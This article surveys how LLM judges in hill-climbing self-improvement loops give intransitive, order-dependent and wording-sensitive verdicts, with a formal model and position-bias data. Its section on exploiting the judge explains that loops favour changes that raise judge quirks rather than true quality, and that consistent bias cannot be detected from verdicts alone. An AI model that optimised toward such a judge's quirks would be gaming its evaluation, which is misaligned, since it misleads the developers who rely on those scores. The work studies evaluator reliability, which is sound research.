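# Intransitive and order-dependent judgments by AI evaluators in hill-climbing self-improvement

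## What does a self-improvement loop need from its judge?

A self-improvement loop repeatedly changes an AI system and keeps the changes that appear to help. In its simplest form, hill climbing, the loop compares the current version of the system (the incumbent) with a changed version (the challenger) and keeps the better one. In several recent systems, a large language model (LLM) makes this comparison when it is prompted to pick the better candidate. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge.

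Self-modifying software is much older than LLMs, and evaluating its changes was already difficult. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two early approaches. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules, relied on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules. The Gödel Machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes its own code only after proving that the change will raise its expected future reward. A loop with an LLM judge has no such user or proof, but its judgments are cheap. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) gives a cost of about 4 cents for one comparison of two coding agents, against 6 dollars for running one agent through 50 programming tasks. Open-ended work such as role-play or essay writing may have no answer key to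 test an agent against.

### One turn of the loop

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, give the loop in about its plainest form. Their method improves a prompt. It begins with a basic prompt, three questions drawn from a dataset, and the answers that a model gives to those questions under that prompt. Each turn then has four steps:

1. An optimizer LLM reads the incumbent prompt and its answers, and writes a new prompt.
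2. A model answers the same three questions under the new prompt.
3. A judge compares the new answers with the incumbent's answers.
4. If the challenger wins, it and its answers become the incumbent. Otherwise the loop discards it.

After ten turns the procedure returns whatever prompt it holds. No step uses a correct answer. Each challenger is compared only with the current incumbent, never with versions the loop has already dropped. The next proposal starts from whichever version won, so a wrong verdict also sets the starting point for the next turn.

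Such loops can edit prompts and other parts of an agent. Ren and colleagues divide an agent into its model's parameters and a surrounding scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are usually faster and easier to undo than retraining, which suits a loop that discards most of its proposals. SIFT, a method from Fu and colleagues, edits a coding agent's source code. The Prompt Duel Optimizer, which Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, edits prompts. Both keep a pool of earlier versions, whereas the plain loop keeps only one. A loop can also rewrite an agent's memory, the notes that the agent stores and retrieves between tasks.

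A pairwise judge picks the better of two candidates, while a pointwise judge scores one candidate at a time and the loop compares the scores. A pointwise judge cannot favour the first or second position, because its prompt contains only one candidate, and fixed scores cannot form a cycle. But scores can be poorly calibrated, and Wu and colleagues consider them a less reliable signal than comparisons for that reason. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier work in which comparisons by moderate-sized LLMs agreed with human preferences better than scores did. However, the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, and the pairwise format doesn't guarantee that the verdicts will be consistent with one another.

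Judges also differ in what they read. In prompt optimization, the judge usually reads outputs, so its verdict on a prompt depends on which questions the loop sampled. The judge in SIFT reads the code of the two agents it compares and never sees a task or a result.

### What a pairwise loop takes for granted

Keeping the winner of each comparison makes sense only if three conditions hold. The verdict must not depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt or on how the instructions are worded. The verdicts must fit one scale, meaning that every version can be given a single number such that the version with the higher number wins. That scale must also track true quality, which is how well a version does what its designers want.

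Developers know that the first assumption is doubtful. *UPA* (2026), a paper on searching for prompts without labelled answers, instructs its judge not to "blindly favor the first response". Xiang and colleagues run four randomized rounds of comparison per turn and concede that this cannot remove the judge's biases entirely. They argue that the overall trend of the optimization still holds because the verdict only serves as a reference for the next round. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, in which the verdict alone decides which prompt is kept.

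A sufficiently consistent judge guarantees that the loop never returns to a version it has left. This holds if the judge is complete (for any two different versions, it names exactly one winner), transitive (if x beats y and y beats z, then x beats z) and noise-free (the same pair always gets the same winner, in either order), and if there are finitely many possible versions, as there are finitely many prompts below a given length.

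A loop whose judge is complete and transitive cannot return to a version it has left. To prove this, call that version x₀, and let the loop move from it to x₁, then x₂ and so on, where each version beat the one before. By transitivity, every later version beats every earlier one. Now suppose the loop returns to x₀, so that xₖ is x₀ for some k of at least 2. Then xₖ₋₁ beats x₀ because it came later. But the loop accepted xₖ, which is x₀, because it beat xₖ₋₁. Each would have to beat the other, which is impossible because a complete judge picks only one winner from each pair.

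If there are n possible versions, the loop can therefore replace its incumbent at most n − 1 times. If the proposer eventually tries every change available from the last incumbent, the loop ends at a version that no available change beats. Ties don't change these results as long as the loop keeps the incumbent in a tie.

The guarantee covers only available edits, so the loop can stop on a minor peak while a version the judge prefers lies several edits away. Under such a judge, one version beats all others (social choice theorists call it the Condorcet winner), but the loop finds it only if some chain of winning edits leads there. The proof also doesn't require the judge to favour quality. A judge that always prefers the longer text, and breaks ties alphabetically, meets every condition, and a loop under that judge climbs steadily towards the longest text it can reach.

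### A model of the verdict

Real judges are noisy, so the three assumptions need a version in terms of probabilities. The standard starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each candidate one positive strength α. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) states it for LLM comparisons in the usual form:

Pr(x beats y) = α(x) / (α(x) + α(y))

If we write α(x) as e raised to the power s(x), the log-odds that x beats y are s(x) − s(y). The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means about 73 percent and 2 about 88 percent.

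The model allows a weaker candidate to win sometimes, but it rules out systematic cycles. As Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) explain in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, the model implies strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Individual verdicts can still form a cycle by chance. If three candidates are equally strong, each comparison is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic, so a quarter of such triples look intransitive even though the judge has no cyclic preference.

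An LLM judge needs more terms than this. The following model is a synthesis built on Bradley-Terry, and no single paper contains it. Let L(x,y) be the log-odds that the judge picks x over y when x comes first in the prompt. Then

L(x,y) = (q(x) − q(y)) + (h(x) − h(y)) + c(x,y) + b

and each verdict is a random draw with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−L(x,y))) of going to x.

Here q is true quality. The term h represents judge quirks, which are features the judge consistently favours even though they don't raise true quality. These might include length or a confident tone. The cyclic term c, with c(x,y) = −c(y,x), covers preferences that depend on the particular pair and can't be placed on a common scale. The position term b is positive if the judge favours whatever comes first and negative if it favours whatever comes second.

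Most parts of the model have precedents. Liusie and colleagues add a position parameter to Bradley-Terry for LLM judges, and Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, add a cyclic term to Elo ratings, the chess version of Bradley-Terry. The model splits the single scale into q and h to suit the loop, because designers want q but the judge rewards both.

An invented example shows how the position term can decide which version is favoured. Suppose the challenger is slightly better than the incumbent, by 0.3 in q, with h and c at zero and b at 0.8. If the incumbent comes first, the log-odds in its favour are 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and it wins 62 percent of the time. If the challenger comes first, the log-odds in its favour are 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and it wins 75 percent of the time.

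By convention, the formula expresses true quality q in log-odds, so if a judge gives quality too little weight, its h partly cancels q. The formula also uses the same position term b for all pairs, although position may affect a real judge more for some pairs than for others. If b can vary by pair, the formula can describe any set of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because every function of an ordered pair is the sum of a part that changes sign when the two items swap places and a part that stays the same.

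### Separating the cyclic part

The split between a common scale and a cyclic remainder comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), which treats pairwise preferences as a flow along the edges of a graph whose nodes are the candidates. A flow that comes from a single scale behaves like height on a map, in that the ups and downs around any closed walk cancel. The combinatorial Hodge decomposition splits any set of preferences into the closest flow of that kind and a cyclic remainder. When the data cover every pair, the split is unique and the remainder sums to zero for each candidate across all its rivals. The term c must also sum to zero in this way, or it could include part of an ordinary difference in strength.

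Balduzzi and colleagues apply the split to log-odds, where a single scale fits if and only if the log-odds of x over y, y over z and z over x sum to zero for every triple. Suppose the log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. They sum to 2.4, so no single scale fits. Each candidate's place on the best scale is its average log-odds over the three candidates, counting zero against itself, which gives A 0.2, B 0 and C −0.2. Subtracting the differences on this scale leaves a cyclic component of 0.8 in each of the three pairings, which is large enough that C beats A despite ranking last on the scale.

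Such patterns occur in practice, and rating the competitors on a single scale gives misleading results. Balduzzi and colleagues re-examined results among Go programs in which one AlphaGo variant beat a second 70 percent of the time, the second always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the first 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while a model with a cyclic term predicted the right one in all three. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not be error or noise. Even one person can produce them by weighing several criteria at once, and a judge prompted to assess accuracy, completeness and clarity together may do the same.

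A hill-climbing loop's own records cannot reveal the cyclic part c if each challenger is new and meets only the current incumbent. The comparisons then form a tree, which has no cycles, so some single scale always fits their log-odds perfectly, however large c is. Detecting c requires comparisons that the loop does not otherwise need, such as the current incumbent against a version from several turns back. The split between h and c also depends on the pool of candidates, and it can shift when a new version with a cyclic relation to the others joins.

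### What more verdicts can and cannot reveal

The wording of the judge's prompt can change h, c and b, but not q, which depends on what the designers want. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining several LLM judges, notes that the probabilities from the two orders of a pair may not add up to 1, depending on candidate order or prompt formatting. Asking the judge to reward thoroughness could raise h for long answers, and warning it against favoring the first response is an attempt to shrink b. If the judge's prompt changes between turns, the loop may therefore be optimizing for something different each time.

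If the wording is fixed, extra comparisons can reveal much of what goes wrong. Repeating the same pair in the same order shows how random the verdict is and gives an estimate of L. If the developers fix the sampling so that identical prompts get identical verdicts, repeats add nothing, but the probability the model assigns to each verdict may serve instead. Swapping the order isolates the position term, because L(x,y) + L(y,x) = 2b. Half the difference, (L(x,y) − L(y,x))/2, does not contain b, and summing it around a triple also cancels q and h, leaving only c. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders, as Liusie and colleagues describe, is a simpler way to remove the preference for a position.

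Repeating comparisons and checking triples for cycles detect different faults. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking method that shuffles the candidates at random on each run and then answers every comparison according to that order. Its verdicts are perfectly transitive within a run, but they are worthless because they change at random between runs. The paper also describes a method that contradicts itself in the same way every time and always outputs the same ranking. Repeats would miss those contradictions, but checking triples can find them.

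None of this separates q from h. Adding any function g of the candidates to q and subtracting it from h leaves the sum q + h unchanged, along with every probability in the model. No number of verdicts, in any order or combination, can therefore distinguish the original q and h from the altered pair. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own diagnostics, which "cannot detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way". Separating q from h takes evidence from outside the judge, such as human ratings or held-out accuracy, which is the system's performance on test items that weren't used to choose what to keep.

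A loop selects for changes that exploit this blind spot because its target is q + h. A challenger that gains a point of h is as likely to be accepted as one that gains a point of q. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

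## How often does the order of the two candidates decide the verdict?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt. When researchers showed judges the same pairs in both orders, between 16 and 78 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the texts. Verdicts changed most often when the two candidates were close in quality, which is common in a hill-climbing loop because a challenger may differ from the incumbent by only a small edit.

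### Measuring the effect of order

The basic test runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the candidates the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which established LLM judging as a method, defines consistency as the percentage of cases in which the judge's result is the same in both orders. The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which the result changes.

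Neither number shows which position the judge favours. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) therefore counts how often, among the pairs that flipped, the judge chose whichever text came first. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses a coarser measure, here called the imbalance. It pools the verdicts from both orders of every pair, takes the share that went to the first position, and reports that share's distance from one half.

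The flip rate and the imbalance can differ widely. Suppose there are no ties, and the judge picks the first place in both orders for a share f of the pairs and the second place in both orders for a share s. Every other pair gives one verdict to each place. The first place then receives

f + (1 − f − s)/2 = 1/2 + (f − s)/2

of all verdicts. The imbalance is |f − s|/2, while the flip rate is f + s. Flips in opposite directions cancel in the imbalance, so a judge could flip on every pair and still have an imbalance of zero. In the other direction, the flip rate must be at least twice the imbalance.

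Some flips are chance, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, measured both effects in one judge, qwen3.5. Swapping the order reversed 60.9 percent of its verdicts, whereas repeating the identical query reversed 10.5 percent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 each compare two models' text answers to 80 prompts, ten times in each order. With the order fixed, the flip rate between runs was 6 to 8 percent for Gemini and about 3 percent for Claude.

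### When order outweighs quality

The model from the previous section gives an exact condition for when order matters most. Let d be the gap in true quality between the better and the worse candidate, in log-odds, and let b be the position term. If judge quirks and cyclic preferences are set to zero, the log-odds that the better candidate wins are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second.

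If the gap is 0.4 and the position term is 1.0, the better candidate has log-odds of 1.4 when it comes first, so it wins 80 percent of the time. When it comes second, its log-odds fall to −0.6 and it wins 35 percent of the time. A judge with no position bias would pick it 60 percent of the time in either order.

When b is positive, the better candidate is always more likely to win if it comes first. If it comes second, it is more likely to win only when the gap d is larger than b. Order therefore decides the likelier verdict whenever d is smaller than b. The same holds for a judge that favours the second place, with the absolute value of b in place of b. When b is 1.0, order decides the likelier verdict for every pair on which an unbiased judge would pick the better candidate less than 73 percent of the time. With the same b and a gap of 3.0, the better candidate is more likely to win in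 either order, but it wins 98 percent of the time when it comes first and 88 percent when it comes second.

If the two verdicts are independent draws, the same numbers imply a flip rate of 59 percent at a gap of 0.4 and 13 percent at a gap of 3.0. But if the judge had no position bias, its verdicts would still differ 48 percent of the time at a gap of 0.4 by chance. A high flip rate on close pairs is therefore weak evidence of position bias unless the researchers also measured how often the verdict changes when the order stays the same.

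So far b, the push towards one position, has been the same for every pair. If b varies, the rule still applies, but each pair has its own threshold. Suppose b is 1.0 for half the pairs and −1.0 for the other half, with similar gaps in both halves. The average push and the imbalance are then zero, but order still decides the likelier verdict on every pair with a gap below 1.0.

The worked example also shows that a constant b produces more flips on close pairs than on distant ones, so finding more flips on close pairs is not evidence that b varies. Showing that b varies requires detecting a change in its size or direction.

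### Flip rates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured the response shown first. The same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* that swapping the order of two responses can reverse the verdict. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that the favoured position differs between models, since GPT-4 tends to favour the first response and ChatGPT the second.

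Lin Shi and colleagues followed with a larger study, *Judging the Judges* (2025). According to *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), that study found that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Brocai and Becker call Shi's study the most thorough analysis to date and highlight its finding that order affects pairs of similar quality far more than pairs that differ widely in quality. Norman and colleagues cite Wang's and Shi's teams for flip rates between 25 and 50 percent.

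Later figures mostly fall in or near that range, with some much higher. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that, across 1,120 pairs of answers, the verdict failed to reverse properly after a swap 25.3 percent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 percent with a small Qwen 3 model and 76.2 percent with Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot responses that contained advertising, and could declare a tie. Their average error after a swap was 31.4 percent, and the best judge's was 24.4 percent. Neither figure excludes the flips that would happen by chance.

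Swap-consistency figures also exist for judges released in 2026, including two small models in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family. Brocai and Becker tested these two and four open-weight models on two sets of 200 texts with human ratings. One set contains excerpts from school reading material that teachers had compared for ease of understanding (the CLEAR corpus), and the other contains graded student essays (ASAP 2.0). They sorted the pairs by the gap between the two texts' human ratings. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the reading excerpts, then for the essays.

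| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter | Flipped pairs that went to the first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% / 79% | 72% / 74% | 90% / 85% | 61% / 21% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% / 73% | 66% / 62% | 96% / 84% | 97% / 3% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 79% / 78% | 70% / 65% | 92% / 94% | 89% / 2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 84% / 83% | 73% / 77% | 97% / 94% | 89% / 2% |
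| Gemma-3-4B | 22% / 34% | 9% / 19% | 46% / 53% | 100% / 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% / 84% | 57% / 78% | 96% / 95% | 99% / 86% |

Every judge was more consistent on distant pairs than on close ones, as the rule predicts, but consistency stayed below 100 percent even on the most distant quarter of pairs. Brocai and Becker suggest that some pairs are close for the judges even though humans rank them far apart. In the model, the relevant gap is the gap for the judge, which depends on the judge's quirks as well as true quality.

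Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about position bias. When many texts are ranked together, mistakes on close pairs matter little because they only swap neighbours. Across their 12 combinations of judge and corpus, consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly with the accuracy of the final ranking (0.90), while consistency on close pairs correlated weakly (0.25), and the weak correlation could easily be chance. This reasoning suits leaderboards better than loops, because a loop doesn't average its verdicts into a ranking. If its challengers are small edits, a loop also depends on close pairs, where these judges were least reliable.

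### Does each judge have a fixed favourite place?

The last column of the table is evidence against a constant b, which would have the same sign on both corpora. GPT-5.4-mini favoured the first place in 97 percent of its flipped pairs on the reading excerpts, but in only 3 percent on the essays. Both Ministral models reversed almost as sharply, and GPT-5.4-nano reversed more mildly. Only the two Gemma models favoured the first place on both corpora. The four models that reversed need at least a different b for each task.

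Measured position bias can also differ widely between studies of the same judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) tests three judges on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 samples. It chose whichever candidate came second in both orders on 794 of them, and whichever came first on only one. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second place, with 273 samples against 27 for the first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer order-dependent samples and a weaker preference, with 68 for the second place and 38 for the first. But on MT-Bench, a set of questions and answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues measured an imbalance of just 0.041 for the same Claude model. The two studies used different texts and measures, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the difference, but a single number for Claude Haiku 4.5 would be misleading.

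Norman and colleagues measured the imbalance for 21 judges at temperature 0, which minimises random variation. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If ties are left out, 0.192 implies a flip rate of at least 38 percent. The ten judges in the group that includes the frontier models of April 2026 averaged 0.036, and the other eleven averaged 0.062. Claude Opus 4.6 had an imbalance of 0.004 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038, but GPT-5.4 had 0.083, compared with 0.013 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A judge with a low imbalance can still flip often, because pushes in opposite directions on different questions cancel out. GPT-5.4-mini had one of the smallest imbalances in this study but flipped on 20 to 27 percent of pairs in Brocai and Becker's.

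### Estimating the position term

Cai and colleagues added a position term to the Bradley-Terry model, a constant b for each judge. They queried 21 judges on three benchmarks in both orders, which produced more than 410,000 judgments. The fitted b varied substantially in size and sign, and broadly tracked how often each judge flipped its verdict when the order was reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five judges that flipped most on Chatbot Arena, a large set of user questions.

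They also prove what is needed to recover b from the data. The comparisons must connect all the candidates and include at least one closed walk around which the position terms do not cancel. The shortest such walk is one pair shown in both orders. A walk through three candidates also works, even if no pair appears in both orders. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the strengths cancel and the three log-odds sum to 3b. But this design assumes that the judge has no cyclic preferences, which would add to the same sum.

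A plain loop's records contain no closed walks, so they cannot show the order effect b or cyclic preferences, even if the loop picks the order at random each turn.

If b varies by pair, a constant estimate still approximates the average. When Cai and colleagues simulated b varying between pairs with a standard deviation of up to 1.0, the typical error in the estimated average rose from 0.039 to only 0.114. But the average doesn't show on which pairs order decides the verdict, and many pairs in this simulation would have had a b far from the average.

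### Two results that need care

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a strong preference for the response in first position, but its design confounds position with content. Two judges compared a response from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o on 29 questions, 50 times per question. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the first response won most comparisons on 21 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17, which is compatible with chance.

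According to the paper, the order was random across trials. But the paper uses "A" both for the response that came first and for the one that GPT-4o-mini wrote, and it doesn't break the results down by order. If A means GPT-4o-mini's response, the 21 wins show a preference for that model's answers, and randomising the order would have removed most of the effect of position. If A means the first place, the judge must have paid remarkably little attention to content, because on at least eight questions it chose the same place in all 50 trials, whichever response was there. If the order never actually changed, either position or content could explain the wins. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own answers. The 21 of 29 is therefore not a usable estimate of position bias, and in *BayesJudge*'s swapped comparisons the same model leaned towards the second place.

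Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found that order had only a small effect. They asked GPT-5.2 to rank five responses at once, randomly shuffled each time, and collected 15,000 rankings. If order had no effect, the top-ranked response would appear in each position about 20 percent of the time. The actual figures ranged from 17.9 to 22.4 percent, and the correlation between a response's position and its rank was 0.047.

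Both figures are averages over all questions, so opposite order effects could cancel here too. Agreement among the five rankings of the same responses is more informative. Their average Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently, was 0.776. About 11 percent of pairs therefore switched places between one ranking and another, from presentation order and chance combined. This is low compared with the flip rates above, but a random reshuffle reverses any given pair only half the time, and one of the five models had no preference training and usually lost, which made many comparisons easy. Ranking five responses is also a different task from choosing between two.

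### What causes it

The image-editing study repeated identical queries and showed that chance alone cannot explain position bias. Norman and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but an imbalance above 0.10. Repeating a comparison in the same order would make such judges look dependable.

Reasoning before the verdict has had mixed effects on the bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures how far apart a judge's judgments are in the two orders, with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning always lowered the average squared difference, even when it raised the average absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so judges without reasoning had fewer extreme discrepancies but sometimes more discrepancy overall. But when judges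 ranked a whole list, those that worked through intermediate steps had the least position bias, and those that wrote the list directly had the most. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three reasoning models would all have an imbalance below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

The evidence on whether more capable judges are more consistent is observational. Gemma-3-12B was far more consistent than Gemma-3-4B on both of Brocai and Becker's corpora, but GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent than the smaller GPT-5.4-nano on the essays. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) compares three judges and finds no support for a steady decline in bias with capability, but notes that three judges are too few to establish one.

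Another explanation is that a judge defaults to one position when it has to choose but finds no clear difference between the candidates. Brocai and Becker interpret the flips on close pairs this way, but a constant bias towards one position would also produce them. If indecision is the cause, allowing ties should help. When *The Format is the Filter* had a DeepSeek model compare a text with itself, the model declared a tie 95.8 percent of the time. However, the same model had a small bias towards the second position when the texts differed, and the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* had high swap errors even though they could declare ties.

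Explanations based on how the models process text remain conjecture. Most LLMs process text from left to right, so their representation of the second candidate can draw on the first, but not the other way round. This asymmetry could cause a bias, but it doesn't predict which position will benefit. The four judges that favored one position on the reading excerpts and the other on the essays contradict any explanation in which the same position always has the advantage. The two corpora differ both in their texts and in the quality being judged, which was ease of reading for the excerpts and essay writing for the essays, so either difference could have caused the switch.

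## How much does the wording of the judge's instructions change its verdict?

Rewording a judge's instructions without changing what they ask for changes some of its verdicts. In the largest study of paraphrased instructions described here, rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by about 18 percentage points when it rated on a five-point scale, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points when it chose between two candidates. But most of those pairs had a clear winner, unlike many of the pairs that a hill-climbing loop produces.

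Besides paraphrasing the question, developers can reorder the criteria or score options, rename the candidates' labels, or ask for the reason before the verdict instead of after it. Reordering and renaming should make no difference. Asking for the reason first might legitimately help, because the judge can then use it to reach the verdict.

### Paraphrasing the question

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 human-labelled items. Each judge answered every item under two wordings of the same question, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The judges also answered identical prompts twice, to measure how much they disagree with themselves without any rewording. The table gives the agreement lost to rewording beyond that baseline, in percentage points. The averages exclude judges that often contradicted themselves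 on identical prompts.

| Judge | Rating a summary from 1 to 5 | Deciding if a statement is correct | Choosing the more relevant passage | Choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.1 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.0 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 13.1 |

The loss is largest for ratings, partly because they offer more options. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five scores into "high" and "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. After correcting for the similarity of models from the same vendor, they could not establish that the average loss on either pairwise task exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. They had no independent check that their paired instructions call for the same judgment, and they tested no OpenAI models.

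When a judge is uncertain, rewording its instructions can change its preference substantially while lowering agreement only slightly. Suppose a judge picks the challenger with probability p under one wording and r under another. Two verdicts agree with probability pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) if the wordings differ, and with probability p² + (1 − p)² or r² + (1 − r)² if the wording is the same. The average of the two same-wording probabilities exceeds the different-wording probability by (p − r)², which is the loss of agreement due to rewording. A rewording that moves the challenger's chances from 60 to 40 percent therefore reverses the likelier winner but lowers agreement by only 4 points. Most judges in this study were much more decisive than that, so an average loss of 4.5 points mostly reflects outright reversals on about one pair in 22.

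The pairs were also easier to judge than those in a self-improvement loop are likely to be. Each relevance pair included a fully relevant passage and one that a human assessor had rejected, and each preference pair had a clear majority of human votes. Yagubyan used pairs of good responses that were closer in quality and found that switching to a second, equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 25 percent of cases. That figure is rough because the test covered only ten questions and two judges, and the majority can change by chance when verdicts on a question are evenly split.

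Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that wording had a large effect on judges that score or classify one text at a time. They gave five models five wordings of each judge prompt and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated. Across wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their results table, although their text gives 0.24. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

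Rewording the judge's instructions can change which system ranks first. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under each wording. On one set of dialogues the ranking never changed, but on a set of factual questions Qwen3.6-Plus ranged from first to fourth place. Individual scores for factual answers had been among the most stable, so the ranking may have changed because the four models performed almost equally well and small shifts in score were enough to reorder them.

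Subasic and colleagues also conclude that newer models share the problem, but their evidence is weak. They report how well GPT-5.1 agreed with GPT-4o, which doesn't show how much GPT-5.1's own scores change with the wording. The table above is better evidence because it shows that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent model, still lost 6 points on ratings, though it was affected less than most judges.

### Reordering score options and criteria

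The prompt of a pointwise judge often lists the possible scores with a description of each, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour certain places in that list. They tested six open-weight judges on a five-point scale under two main conditions:

- **Balanced:** the judge scored each text ten times, with the list rotated and reversed so that every score appeared in every place exactly twice.
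- **Fixed:** the judge scored each text ten times with the list always running from 1 to 5.

In the balanced condition, a judge with no preference for any position would choose each one 20 percent of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31 percent of the time and the first 12 percent. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, at 28 percent compared with 17 percent for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each of the two close to 20 percent of the time.

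Xu and colleagues then averaged the ten scores in each condition and ranked four candidate responses to each prompt. Kendall's τ between the balanced and fixed rankings was 0.65 to 0.85, depending on the judge and dataset, and the top candidate differed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts.

Position bias may not explain all of these differences. GPT-OSS-120B barely favoured any position, yet its top candidate changed on 21 to 38 percent of prompts. At temperature 0, ten readings of the same prompt give nearly identical whole-number scores, so candidates can easily tie. Averaging over different orderings gives finer scores that break these ties. Some of the changes in the top candidate may therefore come from broken ties rather than reversed preferences.

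The order of the criteria in a judge's prompt also affects its scores. In 58 of 60 tests where a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, a criterion's score depended on its place in the list. The largest shift was 0.8 points on the five-point scale. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, reports that clarity scores were about 3.5 percent lower when clarity came last. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion, but 4 when it scored other criteria at the same time.

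### Renaming the candidates' labels

Tests of position bias often label the first candidate A and the second B, so a preference for the letter B looks the same as a preference for the second position. In Padolsey's tests, eight models chose "Response B" about 61 percent of the time. Replacing the letters with abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points, and even changing "Response A" and "Response B" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift it by 5 to 10 points. Part of what researchers measure as position bias may therefore be a preference for a label.

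Telling the judge to be fair did not reliably reduce position bias. With the labels "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. When Xu and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order of the score options, the judges' preference for certain positions hardly changed.

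The effect sizes in Padolsey's tests are only a rough guide. He gives no margins of error, and the models he tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier.

### Asking for the reason before the verdict

An LLM writes its answer from left to right, so if it gives the score first, the score cannot draw on the written reason, and the reason may only justify the score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tested the effect of putting the reason first while tuning a judge of code quality. The judge scored 54 repositories on a five-point scale, and Wahi compared its scores with reference scores after each of six rounds.

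| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 46.3% (25 of 54) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 44.4% (24) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% (25) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% (24) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar fault in frontend code | 42.6% (23) | 0.72 |
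| 6 | Reason before score | 51.9% (28) | 0.57 |

Wahi highlights the rise from 42.6 percent in round five to 51.9 percent in round six. The scoring rubric stayed the same between these rounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of order. However, round five was the worst of the six, and the final judge matched only three more repositories than the baseline did.

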